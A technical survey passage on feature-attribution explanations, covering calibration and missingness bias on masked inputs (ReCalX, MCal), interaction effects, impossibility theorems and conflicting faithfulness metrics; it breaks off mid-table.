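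They then masked words in order of importance, recomputing the scores as they went, and compared the accuracy with that under random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out lowered accuracy by an average of 51.6 points more than random masking did, and integrated gradients by 31.8 points more. Gradient times embedding, the approximation that Feng and colleagues used, did slightly worse than random masking. Madsen and colleagues credit leave-one-out's success to the model's familiarity with masks. But because the test also removes words by masking, the bias that Pham and colleagues described would help leave-one-out here too. Madsen and colleagues did not compare their results with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for models that can't handle masks. Their claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful therefore rests mostly on theory.

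Work on images has moved from random removal to removal guided by explanations. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) trains a selector to pick the most useful patches of an image, then retrains the classifier on those patches along with the full images. It reports better robustness and calibration on corrupted images. However, the selector learns from the true labels, so its choice of patches could give the label away, as the searched pixels did for CIFAR-10. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) instead removes the regions whose removal pushes the model toward a competing class, so that the model has to learn from the rest of the image. It reports accuracy gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings. These performance gains do not establish that attributions for the retrained models are more accurate.

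Each of these training methods produces a new model, and explanations of that model don't help someone who must explain a classifier that is already in use and whose weights can't change. The remaining option is to correct the existing classifier's probabilities afterwards.

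## Measuring and correcting calibration on masked inputs

After training, a small function can correct a classifier's probabilities by adjusting the logits without changing the network. To improve attributions, that function has to work on inputs with missing features. Decker, Tresp and Buettner built one that corrects the model's confidence on such inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, built another that corrects a drift toward certain classes.

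### How calibration error lowers a feature set's score

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, a workshop paper that preceded their longer study, begin with global importance, meaning how much a set of features helps the model over a whole dataset. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's probabilities when it sees only the features in $S$, and $f_\emptyset(x)$ its probabilities when everything is masked. The predictive power of $S$ is the fall in average cross-entropy once the features in $S$ are visible:

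$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[-\log f_\emptyset(X)_Y] - \mathbb{E}[-\log f_S(X)_Y]$$

The subscript $Y$ picks out the probability of the true label. They prove that

$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S(X); Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The baseline bias is the distance between the prediction for a fully masked input and the overall label frequencies $P_Y$. The information is the mutual information between the model's output and the label, or how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the output is known. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The proof takes a few lines:

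1. Group the inputs by the probability vector $q$ that they receive when only $S$ is visible, and let $c$ be the actual label frequencies in a group. The group's average cross-entropy is $-\sum_k c_k \log q_k$.
2. That sum equals the entropy of $c$ plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, q)$.
3. Averaged over all groups, the loss is $H(Y \mid f_S(X)) + \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_S)$, where $H(Y \mid f_S(X))$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the output.
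4. If every fully masked input receives the same prediction, all inputs form one group with label frequencies $P_Y$. The loss is then $H(Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)$.
5. Subtract the loss in step 3 from the loss in step 4. The difference $H(Y) - H(Y \mid f_S(X))$ is the mutual information.

Step 4 holds when masking uses black pixels or average values, or drops every word, because the fully masked input is then always the same. It fails for blurring, because two completely blurred photographs still differ, and for mask tokens, because their number reveals the length of the text. In those cases the masked input still carries some information about the label, so the baseline bias must be replaced with $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_\emptyset) - I(f_\emptyset(X); Y)$.

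Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, and the model gives each of them 0.5 when everything is masked, so the baseline bias is zero. With the features in $S$ visible, its confidence is always 0.95, but it is right only 70% of the time, whichever class it predicts. Then

$$I = \log 2 + 0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.3 \log 0.3 = 0.082$$
$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.7 \log\frac{0.70}{0.95} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.30}{0.05} = 0.324$$

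and the predictive power is about −0.24. These features raise accuracy from 50% to 70% and still score worse than no features at all. Another feature set, with which the model is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.60, scores 0.02. It would rank higher, with only a quarter of the information.

A temperature of about 3.5 lowers the 0.95 to 0.70 and raises the score to 0.082, without changing any predicted label. The information stays the same, because two inputs with different probabilities before scaling still have different probabilities afterwards.

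The baseline bias raises scores. If the model gave one of the two classes a probability of 0.9 on the fully masked input, every feature set's score would rise by 0.51 nats, only because it is measured against such a poor prediction.

The score of −0.24 is correct for this model, because its loss is higher with the features than without them. The score is misleading only to someone who takes it as a measure of how informative the features are. Decker and colleagues interpret importance that way, and the formula supports recalibration only for readers who agree with them.

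### The bound for a single explanation

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it is harder to connect to one explanation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attribution for an input with $d$ features, and $\phi^*(x)$ the attribution that the same method would give if the model were perfectly calibrated on every subset of features. Let $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$ be the largest calibration error on any subset. Decker and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

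$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max} + \sqrt{8 \log(1/\delta)}$$

For a guarantee at 95% probability, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and their squared difference is at most 4. The inequality therefore holds for any two Shapley explanations, even those of two unrelated photographs. The bound is no tighter for a perfectly calibrated model, where $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ are identical. The square root drops below 4 only for guarantees weaker than about 86%, and at 50% it is still 2.4.

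Two standard inequalities produce exactly these terms for Shapley values and show where the bound goes wrong. Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared gap between a model's probability for one label and the calibrated probability by half the KL divergence. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such probabilities, so its squared error, averaged over the dataset, is at most $2\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the square root for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4, but the inequality is useful for the average of many independent draws.

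The result about averages still holds, and it supports Decker and colleagues' practical conclusion that a model needs to be calibrated on the masked inputs an explanation uses, not only on complete ones. It also gives some information about single explanations. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of inputs can have a mean squared error above $40\,\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$, though this bound is useful only when the calibration error is very small.

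### One temperature for each level of masking

Their correction, ReCalX, extends temperature scaling. It divides the share of masked features into ten levels, 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and fits a separate temperature for each:

1. Take labeled examples that the model was not trained on.
2. For each example, draw several random sets of features to mask, with the masked share inside the level.
3. Run the model on these masked copies, and give each copy the label of the complete input.
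4. Choose the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy on all the copies in the level.

When an explanation method later needs a prediction on a masked input, ReCalX looks up the temperature for that share of masking. Keeping the label of the complete input serves the same purpose as in counterfactual training.

Decker and colleagues tested four image classifiers on ImageNet and two kinds of network on tables of data. They masked images with black pixels or blur, and table entries with the average value. This is the largest KL calibration error at any masking level, for a selection of their results:

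| Model and data | Masking | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Black | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | Black | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Black | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet | Black | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Plain network, Pol table | Average | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.168 |
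| Residual network, Credit table | Average | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

With two labels, an error of 0.26 is slightly less than the 0.324 in the example above, and an error of 0.008 corresponds roughly to a confidence of 0.80 where 0.75 would be right.

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete inputs, raised the maximum error in 9 of the 16 combinations of model, data and masking in the main comparison. A network that is underconfident on complete inputs gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on all inputs, including masked ones, where it may already be too high. This probably happened with the ViT, a vision transformer. ReCalX lowered the maximum error in all 16 cases, by 7% to 97%. A few hundred labeled examples gave most of the improvement, and using more than ten levels added little.

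These results count against a 2022 proposal by Scafarto and colleagues to improve explanations by calibrating models on unaltered inputs. Calibrating on those inputs alone often fails to improve calibration on the altered inputs used to compute explanations, or makes it worse. Decker and colleagues credit both this work and Löfström and colleagues' explanations that include information about uncertainty with early evidence that calibration helps.

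A single temperature would not correct calibration at every level of masking, because the calibration error changes with the amount of masking. On ten tabular datasets, the error grew steadily as more features were masked. It also tended to grow for most image models, but ResNet50's error was highest with little masking.

The reported maximum is taken over masking levels, but the theorem needs the maximum over individual subsets. Each level pools a very large number of subsets, whose errors can cancel. For example, the model could be overconfident when the top half of a photograph is missing and underconfident when the bottom half is. The table can therefore understate $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$ but never overstate it. If the reported maximum is used as $\mathrm{CE}^{\max}$, the ViT's figures limit the average squared error of a Shapley value to 0.52 without correction and 0.016 with ReCalX (square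 roots 0.72 and 0.12). Both limits are loose for a photograph cut into dozens of regions, because the regions' Shapley values must add up to no more than 1.

Using a separate temperature for each masking level can also add an error. Suppose the temperature is 1 for the complete text and 2 for texts with a fifth of the words missing, and removing an unimportant word leaves the uncorrected probability at 0.90. The corrected probability drops to 0.75, so the word gets a score of 0.15 although the network ignores it. A model should on average be less confident when words are missing, but ReCalX applies the same temperature at a given level whether the missing word was "superb" or "plot".

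### Whether the explanations improve

In one of three kinds of test, Decker and colleagues ranked the columns of a table by average Shapley value, deleted the top columns, retrained the network and measured how much the loss rose. On a dataset about electricity prices, deleting the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. Wherever the two rankings differed, ReCalX's gave the larger loss. This result fits the formula, because the loss of a newly trained network depends on how much information the deleted columns contain about the label, but it doesn't establish that the original network relied on those columns.

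They also measured stability, by making tiny changes to 200 photographs and recording how much the explanations moved. Lower values are better.

| Model (black pixels) | LIME, average change | LIME, largest change | Kernel SHAP, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.35 → 1.19 | 1.91 → 1.60 | 1.43 → 1.36 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.17 → 0.95 | 1.65 → 1.10 | 1.47 → 1.13 |
| ViT | 1.50 → 1.16 | 2.34 → 1.57 | 1.40 → 1.28 |
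| SigLIP | 1.22 → 0.96 | 1.74 → 1.09 | 1.43 → 1.22 |

Stability improved in every setting tested, though in one the change was only from 0.777 to 0.776. Stability is desirable, but it is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, because an explanation that gave every photograph the same scores would be perfectly stable. Temperatures above 1 move a model in that direction by flattening its outputs.

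In the workshop paper, Decker and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the explanations' importance scores and the regions that people had marked as important for recognizing the object. For Shapley values, the correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with DenseNet, from 0.126 to 0.172 with the ViT and from 0.196 to 0.221 with SigLIP. For LIME, it rose by at most 0.017. The share of positive importance inside the box around the object rose by about two percentage points or less.

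These are measures of plausibility. If a network recognizes pandas by the bamboo, an explanation should highlight the bamboo, but that explanation would score poorly on these measures. Still, changing the temperature alters only the network's confidence, not the features it uses. If the attribution scores then move toward the object, some of the importance outside it was probably an effect of miscalibration.

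### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied a fault that concerns which class a model predicts more than how confident it is. Blacking out parts of a photograph shifted image classifiers toward classes unrelated to it and kept them from using the parts still visible. With this bias, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Their remedy was to use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can leave out the masked ones instead of treating them as black squares.

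In a medical example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan. When they mask parts of the scan away from the tumor, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still fully visible. A removal-based attribution method would therefore score those irrelevant parts as important evidence for the tumor.

To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

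$$\text{missingness bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\text{class frequencies, masked} \,\|\, \text{class frequencies, complete}\bigr)$$

Missingness bias depends on how often a model predicts each label, not on its confidence. If a sentiment classifier labels 50% of complete reviews and 80% of masked reviews as negative, its missingness bias is 0.19. If it labeled 57% of masked reviews as negative, the bias would be about 0.01.

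The measure assumes that a well-behaved model predicts each class as often with masking as without it, which conflicts with the frequency standard. If 80% of reviews are positive, a perfectly calibrated model predicts "positive" for every review with no words left. Yet its missingness bias on those blank reviews is $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. The measure is fairest when the classes are about equally common and masking leaves plenty of evidence. It can also miss faults, because a model would score zero if masking wrongly changed as many predictions from positive to negative as from negative to positive.

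### MCal

The correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. This is called an affine transformation. It can move probability from one class to another, which a temperature can't do. With four classes MCal has 20 numbers to fit. With ImageNet's thousand it would have about a million and would easily overfit, so for large numbers of classes Sridhar and colleagues recommend regularization or a diagonal $W$.

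They fit $W$ and $b$ by minimizing cross-entropy between the corrected prediction on a masked input and the label the model predicted for the complete input, so they need no true labels. Like Decker and colleagues, they found that the fault varies with the amount of masking, and recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

They tested a vision transformer on three collections of medical images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on three tables. To mask features, they replaced image patches with black, words with a made-up placeholder word, and table entries with the average. For the retrained models, they masked half of each input's features at random during training. Lower missingness bias is better.

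| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
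| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart table | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal calibrated better than retraining on every dataset except the brain scans. The comparison somewhat favored MCal, because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while retraining produced one model for all of them. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Accuracy on masked inputs stayed about the same or improved.

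Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, meaning that the network still extracts the evidence from the unmasked parts and only the final scores are off. Their results support this for the datasets they used, where adjusting a handful of logits restored the balance of classes and kept the accuracy. That could not have happened if masking had destroyed the evidence inside the network. They acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in other kinds of model.

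They also prove that the training objective is convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. For complete inputs, though, the objective has no minimum, because the target is the class with the highest logit and scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss. The longer the fitting runs, the closer the confidence on complete inputs gets to 1, whatever the model's accuracy. This alone is a reason not to treat MCal's probabilities as calibrated.

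### Why a temperature cannot remove class skew

Scaling by a positive temperature doesn't change predicted labels, so it can't change missingness bias, which is computed only from those labels. Temperature scaling left the bias unchanged on the tables and nearly unchanged on the images, where the small differences may come from different random maskings. The jump to 0.781 on MedMCQA can't come from a positive temperature, but a negative fitted temperature would explain it, because it reverses the order of the logits.

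An invented example shows the difference between the two faults. Half of the masked reviews still contain some praise, and 70% of those are positive. The other half still contain a complaint, and 30% of those are positive. The classifier leans toward "negative" whenever words are missing.

| What remains of the review | Share positive | Model's probability of "positive" | With the best temperature (3.4) | With the best affine correction |
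|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some praise | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| A complaint | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Temperature scaling cuts the KL calibration error from 0.17 to 0.06, but the classifier still labels every one of these reviews negative, though half are positive. The affine correction, which multiplies the log-odds by 0.95 and adds 1.23, fixes both the labels and the confidence.

So missingness bias may remain even if calibration error is low after ReCalX, and the confidence may still be wrong even if missingness bias is low after MCal. Sridhar and colleagues make the same distinction, describing Decker and colleagues' work as about confidence and their own as about systematic class skew.

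The affine correction in the example fits so well because it uses true labels. MCal uses the model's own predictions instead. Suppose that, given the complete texts of a group of masked reviews, the model predicts "positive" for 90% of them, but 75% really are positive. MCal's target for that group is 0.90, and ReCalX's is 0.75. Fitting MCal's matrix to true labels would in principle address both faults, but it would require labeled data.

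### MCal's sufficiency scores

On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had lower (better) sufficiency after MCal. But MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction on masked inputs, which should lower sufficiency for almost any choice of features. If keeping only a random third of the patches lowers the probability of "tumor" from 0.95 to 0.30 before MCal but only to 0.80 after it, sufficiency improves from 0.65 to 0.15 even though no explanation method chose the patches. A fair test would compare LIME's features with random ones both before and after MCal, and count only the change in LIME's advantage.

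Comprehensiveness also fell. Sridhar and colleagues call this metric sensitivity and count the fall as an improvement in the model's robustness, but it would usually be interpreted as a sign of worse explanations. As with counterfactual training, the model changed along with the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

### Masked text

The exam questions are the only text in either project. Decker and colleagues tested images and tables and named natural language as future work in the workshop paper. Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias and accuracy on the questions but not calibration error, so their results don't show whether Llama's confidence matches its accuracy when words are missing from the questions.

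The questions are an unusually clean test of class skew because the labels are the letters of the answer options, and nothing about medicine should make "A" more popular when words are missing. A skew of 0.16 or 0.19 is therefore hard to defend as a sensible response to less evidence. The skew also depended heavily on the removal method. Blocking the model's attention to the missing words, instead of inserting the placeholder, reduced missingness bias from 0.161 to 0.027 on MedQA but only from 0.189 to 0.140 on MedMCQA. Dropping the words reduced it slightly on MedQA (to 0.150) and increased it on MedMCQA (to 0.259).

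Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a model available only through an online service. In one example, the model had to identify the drug behind a patient's symptoms. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the candidate drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. Sridhar and colleagues present this as a case study that experts would need to check. MCal needs the model's logits for each answer, which not every online service provides.

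Measuring calibration on masked text would take little more than ReCalX's first three steps: mask labeled reviews at several rates, run the classifier, and compare its confidence with its accuracy at each rate. The image results don't reliably predict the results for text. Across four image classifiers tested with black pixels as the mask, the maximum calibration error ranged from 0.20 to 0.42, and for the ViT it was seven times as high with black pixels as with blur.

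### Which model the explanation describes

Decker and colleagues chose temperature scaling partly because it preserves every predicted label, so they reason that recalibration doesn't alter the behavior being explained. That is convincing if "behavior" means the label, but LIME and Shapley values explain a probability, which ReCalX changes. MCal goes further because it is meant to change labels on masked inputs. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal turns one classifier into another, and they assume that people will use the corrected one.

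If the corrected classifier also makes the decisions, the explanations and decisions come from the same system. The difficulty arises when a developer applies the correction only to compute explanations and still uses the original classifier for decisions. In the running example, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.90 for "dull plot but superb acting" and 0.25 without "superb", where the true frequency was 0.70. Adding 1.95 to the log-odds of every text with one word missing raises the 0.25 to 0.70, but it also raises the probability without "but" from 0.78 to 0.96. If the complete review stays at 0.90, the score of "superb" falls from 0.65 to 0.20 and that of "but" from 0.12 to −0.06.

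A researcher studying film reviews would want the new scores, because they come closer to measuring how well "superb" predicts whether a review is positive. A reviewer who wants to know how to change the classifier's verdict needs the old scores, which describe what the original classifier does.

When words are dropped, the correction also depends on the fraction removed, which can't be determined from the remaining text. The explanation software treats "dull plot but acting" as a five-word review with one word missing, so it corrects for 20% masking. If a person deletes "superb" and submits the remaining four words as a complete review, the original classifier gives it 0.25, whereas the corrected attribution implies 0.70 for the same words.

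## What an attribution can prove about predictions on other inputs

An attribution gives one number per word, which is often too little to describe how words jointly affect the model's output. Removing a word with a score of 0.5 therefore may not lower the output by about 0.5, though people tend to read the score that way. Miscalibration on altered inputs can distort the scores, but this reading can fail even when the model predicts correctly on every altered input.

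### Three models with the same scores

Three hypothetical sentiment classifiers label reviews in which only the words "superb" and "moving" matter. All three give "positive" a probability of 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. When only one word is present, the additive model outputs 0.5, the "either word" model outputs 1 and the "both words" model outputs 0. Each classifier learned from its own dataset and matches the true frequencies there, so none of these outputs is a mistake.

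For two words, the Shapley value is an average over just two orders. For "superb" ($s$), with "moving" ($m$) as the other word, it is

$$\phi_s = \tfrac12\,[f(s) - f(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[f(s,m) - f(m)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[f(s) - f(m)]$$

The last bracket is zero in all three models, so both words always score 0.5.

| Model | Neither word | One word | Both words | Shapley values | Fall after removing one word |
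|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Only the additive model behaves as the scores suggest. Integrated gradients also splits the credit evenly for a "both words" model that multiplies two numbers, each 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and both numbers rise together along that line. LIME gives 0.5 per word for all three models if it weights the four possible inputs equally. Its three linear fits differ only in their constant term, which a heatmap doesn't show.

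Leave-one-out does distinguish the models, because its scores are the last column of the table. But in the "either word" model it gives each word a score of zero, even though removing both words changes the output from 1 to 0.

Longer texts make the problem worse. Removing some but not all of the words from a text of $n$ words can produce $2^n - 2$ versions. If we know the outputs for the full and empty texts, we also know the sum of the Shapley values, so the values add only $n-1$ independent equations. A five-word text gives 4 equations for 30 unknown outputs. The scores can still predict those outputs well if the model is close to additive, but we can't tell from the scores whether it is.

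Even the order of the scores may not show which feature would change the output most if set to zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent, have mean zero, and all equal 1 in the input being explained. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, but setting $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting $X_1$ to zero lowers it by 1.

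### How far real models are from additive

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of interaction in a sentiment classifier. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Replacing "never" with a mask token changes the prediction to negative, although a reader would expect from the scores that "fails" would make the prediction more positive on its own.

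They measure how well an explanation forecasts the model's outputs on randomly masked texts. Let $\hat f(S)$ be the forecast when only the words in $S$ remain, and $\bar f$ the model's average output over all masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

A perfect forecast has an $R^2$ of 1, and always guessing the average has an $R^2$ of 0. For the three invented models, adding up the Shapley values of the remaining words gives an $R^2$ of 1 for the additive model and 0.33 for the other two. For a model that takes three words and needs all of them, the $R^2$ is −0.90, so guessing the average would be more accurate than using the explanation.

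This happens with real models too. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) notes that SHAP had an $R^2$ below zero in the earlier experiments. This is partly because Shapley values give most weight to nearly full and nearly empty texts, while the random masks used in the test usually leave about half the words. Butler and colleagues therefore compared their own method with a linear model fitted directly to randomly masked inputs. On film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned photographs, allowing for interactions improved the predictions by about 15% to 25% on average.

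*Faith-Shap* (2022) adds scores for groups of words to the Shapley approach, and these can recover information that single-word scores lose. In the two-word example, if the pair's score is its joint effect minus the effects of each word alone, it is 0 for the additive model, −1 for "either word" and 1 for "both words". Because there are so many possible groups, Butler and colleagues avoid listing them all by fitting decision trees to the masked outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. In their most thorough setting, a 256-word review still takes about 16,000 model runs.

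### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't guarantee correct forecasts. The family has two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

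Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

The theorems concern numerical features and ask how the output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its actual value. They assume that the baseline includes some values outside that range. They also assume a rich class of possible models, one that allows the local behavior in question to continue outside the range in straight-line pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Under these assumptions, any local behavior is compatible with any score:

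1. Choose a local behavior $g$ for feature $j$ and a target score $\phi$.
2. Take a model $h$ that depends on feature $j$ alone. Linearity and completeness force the feature's score to be $h(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[h(X_j)]$, where the average is over the baseline.
3. Set $h$ equal to $g$ inside the range. This fixes $h(x_j)$ and leaves $h$ free elsewhere.
4. Raise or lower $h$ outside the range until its baseline average is $g(x_j) - \phi$.

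In an invented example of this result, a feature runs from 0 to 100, the baseline values are spread evenly, and the input to explain has the value 50. Straight lines connect the points in the table.

| Feature value | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Models A and B both output 0.6 when the feature is 50 and 0.4 on average, so the feature's attribution score is 0.2 in each. Raising the feature from 50 to 60 increases A's output and lowers B's. Someone who sees only the score can't know whether to raise or lower the feature to increase the output.

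Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in the language of hypothesis tests. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that behave like A near the input, that a person correctly answers "rising". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "falling" over all models that behave like B. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

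A rule that is right 90% of the time on every model like A is right at most 10% of the time on some model like B. Guessing "A" at random 90% of the time already achieves this limit.

This result limits what can be guaranteed, but attributions could be more reliable on typical models than on the worst ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple polynomials $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they report that the sign of the score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. This is true if the baseline averages zero, but their stated condition also allows a baseline fixed at 0.87 with $n = 2$, for which the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

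Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and a version of LIME that adds small amounts of noise did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

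The theorems do not directly cover deleting words. If a word can only be present or absent, and the baseline is its absence, the score in step 2 is exactly the effect of removing it, so nothing is left to adjust in step 4. Attributions for text fail because of interactions between words, as in the two-word example.

### Simpler models and direct queries

The impossibility result depends on how many models a person has to consider. If the model is known to be linear, all the methods above recover its behavior exactly. But Bilodeau and colleagues' proof still works if the only restriction is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

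Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied how simple a model must be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone did not rule out. Even by this weak standard, SHAP with independent replacement is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values depend on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can place any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions and assign them any outputs without changing the SHAP values. A tree with at most $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can't isolate arbitrarily many inputs this way, and SHAP becomes informative.

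Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a deep tree can match any finite number of them. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP can be uninformative for much simpler models if two features are always equal, as A and B were in the earlier dispute over independent and plausible replacement.

Günther and colleagues credit an explanation only with the models it rules out with certainty, however unlikely the remaining models are. But trained models are not arbitrary deep trees, and a person who has seen many explanations may reasonably generalize from them. They leave a probabilistic version for future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging, but not where people rely on them for medical or legal decisions. Their results cover tabular data and have not been extended to text.

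Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding what one wants to know and running the model to find out. To check whether a model uses a watermark of ten pixels, one can change the pixels at random many times and see whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about words often take fewer runs. Measuring the effect of deleting one word takes one extra run, and testing every deletion of one or two words from a 300-word review takes 45,150. These runs give the model's output on the altered texts, which is all a test of consistency requires.

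### Why tests of consistency disagree

Since no short list of scores can forecast every altered input, a test has to choose which forecasts to check. One common test is infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues in 2019:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. If the change removes words, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of their scores, and infidelity is the average squared error when that sum is used to predict the drop in output. Lower is better. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the summed scores of random sets of words, all the same size, and the drop in output when each set is removed. Doubling every score changes infidelity but not the correlation.

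Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight such criteria in a common form. Each criterion combines a choice of altered inputs, a rule for what counts as a good response from the model, and a way to combine the results. The eight fall into three groups:

| Group | What the explanation should get right | Criteria |
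|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Scores match or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the important features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support | The important features are enough, or the others matter little | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

AOPC perturbs features in order of importance and averages the drops in the model's output. Insertion AUC restores features in the same order. PGI adds noise to the important features and PGU adds it to the unimportant ones, and both measure changes in the output in either direction.

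Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other on the same model and input. Their example has four features, which can stand for words A, B, C and D. Rescaled to probabilities, the model's output is 1.00 for the full text and takes these values when words are missing:

| Words kept | BCD | ACD | ABD | ABC | AB | CD | BC | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
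| Output | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

To compare three explanations, we compute infidelity by removing one word at a time, and we compute the other two measures using each explanation's top two words.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
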